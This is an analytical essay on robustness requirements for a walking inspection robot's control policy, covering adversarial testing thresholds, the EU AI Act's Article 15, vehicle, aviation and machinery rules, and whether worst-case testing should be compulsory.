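| Item | Requirement for the inspection robot |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Pump halls closed to the public; dry or wet concrete; steel stairs up to 35° steep; up to 1 m/s; payload up to 5 kg |
| Perturbation set | Roll and pitch wrong by up to 4°, changing by up to 0.4° per control step; body speed wrong by up to 0.3 m/s; terrain heights shifted by up to 4 cm; readings up to 40 ms late; all of these at once, with any velocity command an operator could give |
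| Adversary's access | The true state and the policy's weights, in simulation; ten training runs with each of two algorithms; no changes to joint readings |
| Failure event | The body touches the ground, a foot goes over an open edge, or the robot moves faster than 0.3 m/s within half a metre of a person |
| Pass threshold | No failure in 1,000 episodes against each adversary; with errors replayed from site recordings, less than one failure per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence |
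| Hardware evidence | No falls in 60 harnessed runs of the strongest attacks; responses to small errors within 20% of the simulated ones |
| Retest | After any change to the policy, estimator, sensors or feet; when site recordings exceed a limit; after an unexplained fall; at least once a year |

*Operating conditions* are the places, speeds, weather and tasks that a robot's approval covers. Narrowing them is a legitimate way to meet a robustness requirement. A robot that falls only on stairs can still be useful on one floor, as long as something reliably keeps it off the stairs.

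The limits in the perturbation set should come from recordings of the robot's own errors. The largest error in a stated number of hours, plus a margin, is a better basis than a percentile, because at 50 readings a second the robot would exceed even a 99.9% limit every 20 seconds on average. The set includes velocity commands, although they aren't observations, because they were the deciding factor for ANYmal.

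The tester's adversary can read the robot's true state and network weights, which nobody in the pump hall could, because the aim is to find the worst error within the limits, whatever might cause it. A developer has a motive to train this adversary badly, so an independent tester should train it or at least check the training. One useful control is to run the same procedure on a reference policy with a known weakness. If the procedure can't topple that policy, a pass by the new robot is weak evidence that it is robust.

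The list of failure events doesn't include stopping. A robot that stops in an empty pump hall only delays an inspection, but a factory with narrow corridors should add stopping to the list, because a stopped robot could block an escape route during a fire.

The adversarial threshold concerns whether harmful errors exist, while the hourly threshold concerns how often they occur. To meet the hourly threshold, the robot needs about 3,000 simulated hours without a failure. With 4,096 robots simulated in parallel, that is only 44 minutes each, so the main limit is the amount of recorded data. If the factory has 100 hours of recorded errors, replaying them 30 times fills the 3,000 hours but adds no new error patterns. A pattern that occurs on average once in 500 hours has an 82% chance of being absent from the recordings.

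A strict rule would reject a robot that meets the hourly threshold if an adversary can topple it. A milder rule would accept the robot if the developer showed, with site recordings and harness tests, that the harmful pattern is too rare to matter. The milder rule makes sense for accidents but gives no protection against an attacker, who can produce the pattern on purpose.

The retest rule names the estimator because an update to it changes the policy's observations even if the policy's own weights stay the same.

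### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes the robustness requirement from the cybersecurity one. The paragraph on robustness requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to unintended errors and faults. The paragraph on cybersecurity, which names adversarial examples, requires systems only to be "resilient" to deliberate interference by outsiders.

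Nolte and colleagues conclude that the wording is stricter about accidents than about attacks, perhaps because a provider has more control over its system's faults than over attackers. This division is awkward for robots because the same error can have either cause. A five-metre shift in a drone's position falls under the robustness paragraph if buildings reflecting a satellite signal caused it, but under the cybersecurity paragraph if a spoofer did. An adversarial search finds the damaging error whatever its cause, so its result is relevant to both duties.

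Article 15 sets no numerical threshold. Providers have to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and may leave an acceptable residual risk. The details are left to technical standards, for which the European Commission originally set a deadline of 30 April 2025.

These standards are late, which is one reason why the EU postponed the duties in 2026. Under the amending regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain uses in employment and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. With some exceptions for public authorities, a model that was on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If retraining counts as a significant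 change, a robot whose maker retrains the policy every few months would soon lose this exemption.

Another amendment concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions in that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Those requirements cover adversarial examples, so some developers may be able to meet that part of Article 15 through a law that covers digital products in general.

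Article 15 also requires specific measures against "AI-specific vulnerabilities". The Act does not define these, so Nolte and colleagues propose that a vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the AI model with a conventional program would remove it. Some of the weaknesses in earlier sections might not qualify, because false orientation readings and commands also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 with a conventional controller, and GPS spoofing works on conventional autopilots. The general duty to resist attacks would still cover these weaknesses.

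### Does Article 15 apply to cars, drones and machinery?

It does not apply directly to any of them as products. Annex I of the AI Act divides existing product laws into two groups. Article 15 applies directly to products in Section A, but almost none of the Act applies directly to those in Section B, so the EU has to write the requirements into each product's own law.

| Product | How Article 15 affects it |
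|---|---|
| Cars | Indirectly: the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules |
| Drones and other aircraft | Indirectly, in the same way; the 2026 amendments extended this to more parts of the aviation law |
| Machinery, including most industrial robots | Indirectly since 27 July 2026, when machinery moved from Section A to Section B |
| Medical devices and toys | Directly from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits a requirement because the product's own law protects people equally well |

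The wording for machinery is stronger than for aviation. Aviation rules must take the AI Act's requirements "into account". For machinery, the Commission must add safety requirements that ensure the Act's relevant requirements "are reflected", with a consistent level of protection. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. A machine maker then follows one procedure and, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains, won't in principle need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

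The inspection robot would come under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Until the Commission's additions take effect, the robot has to meet only the regulation's general requirements. These already include protection against corruption of safety-relevant data, and control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard, but they do not set an error size that a controller must tolerate. IBF Solutions, a compliance vendor, reports that the technical standard on corruption is also delayed, and that industry representatives wanted to postpone these two requirements until 11 December 2027.

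The 2026 amendments also make hardware evidence easier to collect. Member states may now let developers test Section B products in the real world before sale to check them against the AI Act's requirements. The developer must first agree on a test plan with the authority.

### Rules and standards for cars

The UN's vehicle cybersecurity rule, Regulation No. 155, covers cars, trucks, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit (text on EUR-Lex). It requires the manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity. An annex lists countermeasures and threats, including counterfeit satellite messages. The regulation is closer to a check of the manufacturer's process than to a test in which a car must withstand a specified sensor error.

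UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, does contain a numerical threshold, but for a different event. If another vehicle cuts in ahead, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

*v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the speed difference. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². For a difference of 10 metres per second, the threshold is 1.18 seconds. A tester can check this on a track. But if the car's sensors overestimate the distance by two metres, they also overestimate the time to collision by 0.2 seconds, and the formula has no term for that.

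ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", fits natural observation errors best. It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as glare blinding a working camera. Developers who follow it look for conditions that trigger such hazards and justify their own acceptance criteria. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which a separate standard covers. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI components in road vehicles and calls for an evidence-based argument that they are safe enough.

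UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centers on the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its operating conditions. It lists what the argument must address but does not set a pass mark for performance. The inspection robot's requirement could be one part of a safety case, which would also have to justify the 4° limit and the accepted rate of one failure per 1,000 hours.

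### Rules for aircraft and walking robots

In its guidance for machine-learning applications, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable under small input changes and robust in adverse conditions, and to identify security threats specific to machine learning. This comes close to requiring adversarial tests, but it is guidance, and applicants choose most of the numbers themselves.

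The gap in standards is largest for walking robots. IEEE (2025) notes that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable without active control. According to BSI, industrial robots that balance actively don't fit the existing standards because the one for driverless trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

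An ISO committee is still reviewing a draft standard for such robots, ISO/CD 25785-1. The draft covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited, so the pump halls would qualify. It doesn't cover hazards related to underground use, explosive atmospheres or nuclear sites, where an employer might especially want to send a robot instead of a person. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. The published summary mentions neither adversarial inputs nor a numerical threshold.

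The AI Act names adversarial examples more clearly than the other laws above, but none of these laws specifies how large an observation error a robot must withstand.

### Should worst-case tests be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory tests is that random tests can miss a weakness, as they did with the simulated ANYmal. A large fleet makes this worse, because every robot with the same policy has the same weakness. Suppose a harmful combination of errors occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation. One robot may never encounter it, but a fleet of 5,000 robots in constant use will encounter it every two hours on average. An attacker who finds the combination can use it against all of them.

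Lopez Pellicer and colleagues consider the defences against GPS spoofing and attacks on a car's internal network relatively mature, but they say camera-based designs bring new weaknesses.

Companies already have a commercial reason to sell robots that stay upright, and careful developers probably run adversarial tests already, so a legal duty to test would mainly affect the others. The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act, which Nolte and colleagues quote, accepts that a company would have to make its product work anyway but argues that legal requirements force "substandard operators" to improve.

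The main objection to a compulsory test is that its result depends on the adversary used. As the Walker2d results showed, a policy can withstand one learned adversary and fail against another trained with a different algorithm. If a law required only "adversarial testing", a developer could choose the weaker adversary and report success. Specifying one attack in detail would encourage developers to train against it, and the specification would soon be outdated. Regulators could avoid both problems by requiring a minimum search effort and a control test, and by letting an independent tester choose the attacks. The tester would need the right skills and access to the developer's simulator, which is a substantial demand on a small company.

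A test requirement doesn't have to prescribe adversarial training, which can reduce performance in ordinary conditions. The developer could instead add a sensor, slow the robot down or keep it off stairs. But a strict pass threshold may make adversarial training the cheapest way to pass.

### Do realistic errors matter more?

Researchers typically allow only perturbations too small for a person to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, question this limit because a real attacker seldom has to respect it. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Wind can also blow a sign down, so a car needs to cope with missing signs even without an attacker. A developer who spends a year on resistance to invisible pixel changes might have prevented more crashes by working on missing signs.

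In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested whether such changes still work in the physical world. They filmed printed stop signs with adversarial patterns on them while moving towards the signs. The patterns worked at some distances and angles, but the network still recognized the signs in most of the images. A moving car gets many views of each sign, so an attack has to work over a range of distances.

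The second argument has held up less well than the first. Stickers redesigned by Wang, Luo and colleagues later worked against simulated cars, but most published attacks failed on commercial cars, so the practical threat from stickers is still smaller than academic tests suggest.

The objection from Gilmer and colleagues is strong against a budget of 1/255 per pixel but much weaker against limits taken from a robot's own error records. In the ANYmal attacks, for instance, the 3° limit was close to the robot's natural errors, and the adversary chose only their direction and timing, so such tests can be both adversarial and realistic.

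Field data is valuable because it includes problems that nobody thought to simulate, as well as conditions that tests limited to small pixel changes leave out, such as the glare and dust in the Tesla investigation. Researchers produce few datasets on such problems. Of the 64 recent works on autonomous systems in the review by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, 32 mainly propose a defence, 17 an attack, and only 4 a dataset.

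A new robot has no field data, and waiting for enough of it means letting the first accidents happen. A company can also record too little to learn from, as NHTSA found with Tesla. Anyone who wants field data to replace adversarial tests should therefore also support requiring companies to record raw sensor readings, estimates and falls. Field data that includes no deliberate attacks is also little help in predicting how the robot would respond to one.

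### Should the whole system carry the requirement?

Anderson and Shumailov argue in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* that detecting an attack and responding to it is much easier than making a network robust by itself. They suggest that a fragile network can even be useful if its failures give early warning.

One example is the Taboo Trap, in which the developer forbids certain internal values of the network and trains it to avoid them on normal inputs. An unfamiliar input, including an adversarial one, tends to produce forbidden values, and enough of them trigger an alarm. Each copy of the network can have a different secret set of forbidden values, so an attack designed on one copy may not work on another. This would reduce the danger that one weakness affects a whole fleet.

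The AI Act also places its duty on the system, which includes the sensors and software around the network. Article 15 lists backup plans and redundancy as ways to achieve robustness. Findings on cars support this approach, since a tracker can make a detector's brief mistakes harmless. A test of the policy alone could also miss failures that matter to the public. Shumailov describes a delivery robot in Berkeley that kept bumping into him until he stepped off the pavement, although as far as he could tell, nobody had tampered with its inputs.

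A system that raises an alarm also needs a safe way to respond to it. Anderson and Shumailov note that some countries require an autonomous vehicle to slow down and stop in its lane when it cannot interpret its surroundings, but acknowledge that even this is harder than it looks. Drones and walking robots often can't just stop. Stopping may also be what an attacker wants. They warn that an adversary could block a nation's streets with immobilized robotaxis.

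The other reply is that a system test can hide a weak component. If a tracker compensates for a poor detector, the car passes, but the weakness reappears when the manufacturer later replaces the tracker to make the car react faster. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring an assessment of each component, followed by a combined one. For the combined assessment, testers have to run the components together rather than add up the separate results, because the harm from a missed detection depends on how the tracker handles it.

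For the inspection robot, this suggests applying the pass threshold to the complete robot, with its estimator and safeguards running, and testing the policy alone to find weaknesses. The company that integrates the robot would then be responsible for the result. It would need enough access to the policy to test it, which the supplier may be unwilling to give.

### The facts behind the disagreement

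Much of the dispute over robust training comes down to how often harmful errors occur in use. Consider an invented robot that falls once per 1,000 hours for ordinary reasons, and *r* times per hour because of rare error patterns. Adversarial training removes 90% of the falls from rare patterns but makes the robot slightly clumsier, so that it falls once per 800 hours for ordinary reasons. Training reduces the total number of falls if

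0.9*r* > 1/800 − 1/1,000

which means that rare patterns must cause more than one fall per 3,600 hours. If they cause one per 500 hours, training is clearly worthwhile. If they cause one per 50,000 hours, it does more harm than good. Nobody has published this number for a walking robot. The other side of the calculation is also uncertain, because the effect of robust training on ordinary performance varied widely between the physical robots tested. If robust training costs nothing, even very rare patterns justify it.

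Attackers change the calculation because their choices determine *r*. Those choices depend on what access they can get and whether an easier method would do the same damage. A radio transmitter that shifts a drone's position estimate is a realistic threat. If an intruder already controls the robot's computer, securing that computer matters more than making the policy robust.

Relying on safeguards is reasonable only if the alarm comes early enough for the fallback to work. In Erba and colleagues' simulations, the drone's failsafe sometimes reacted quickly but still too late. A car approaching a stop sign from 50 metres away has several seconds to respond. Engineers can measure the time available for a given robot by injecting an error and recording when the alarm sounds and when the robot can no longer recover.
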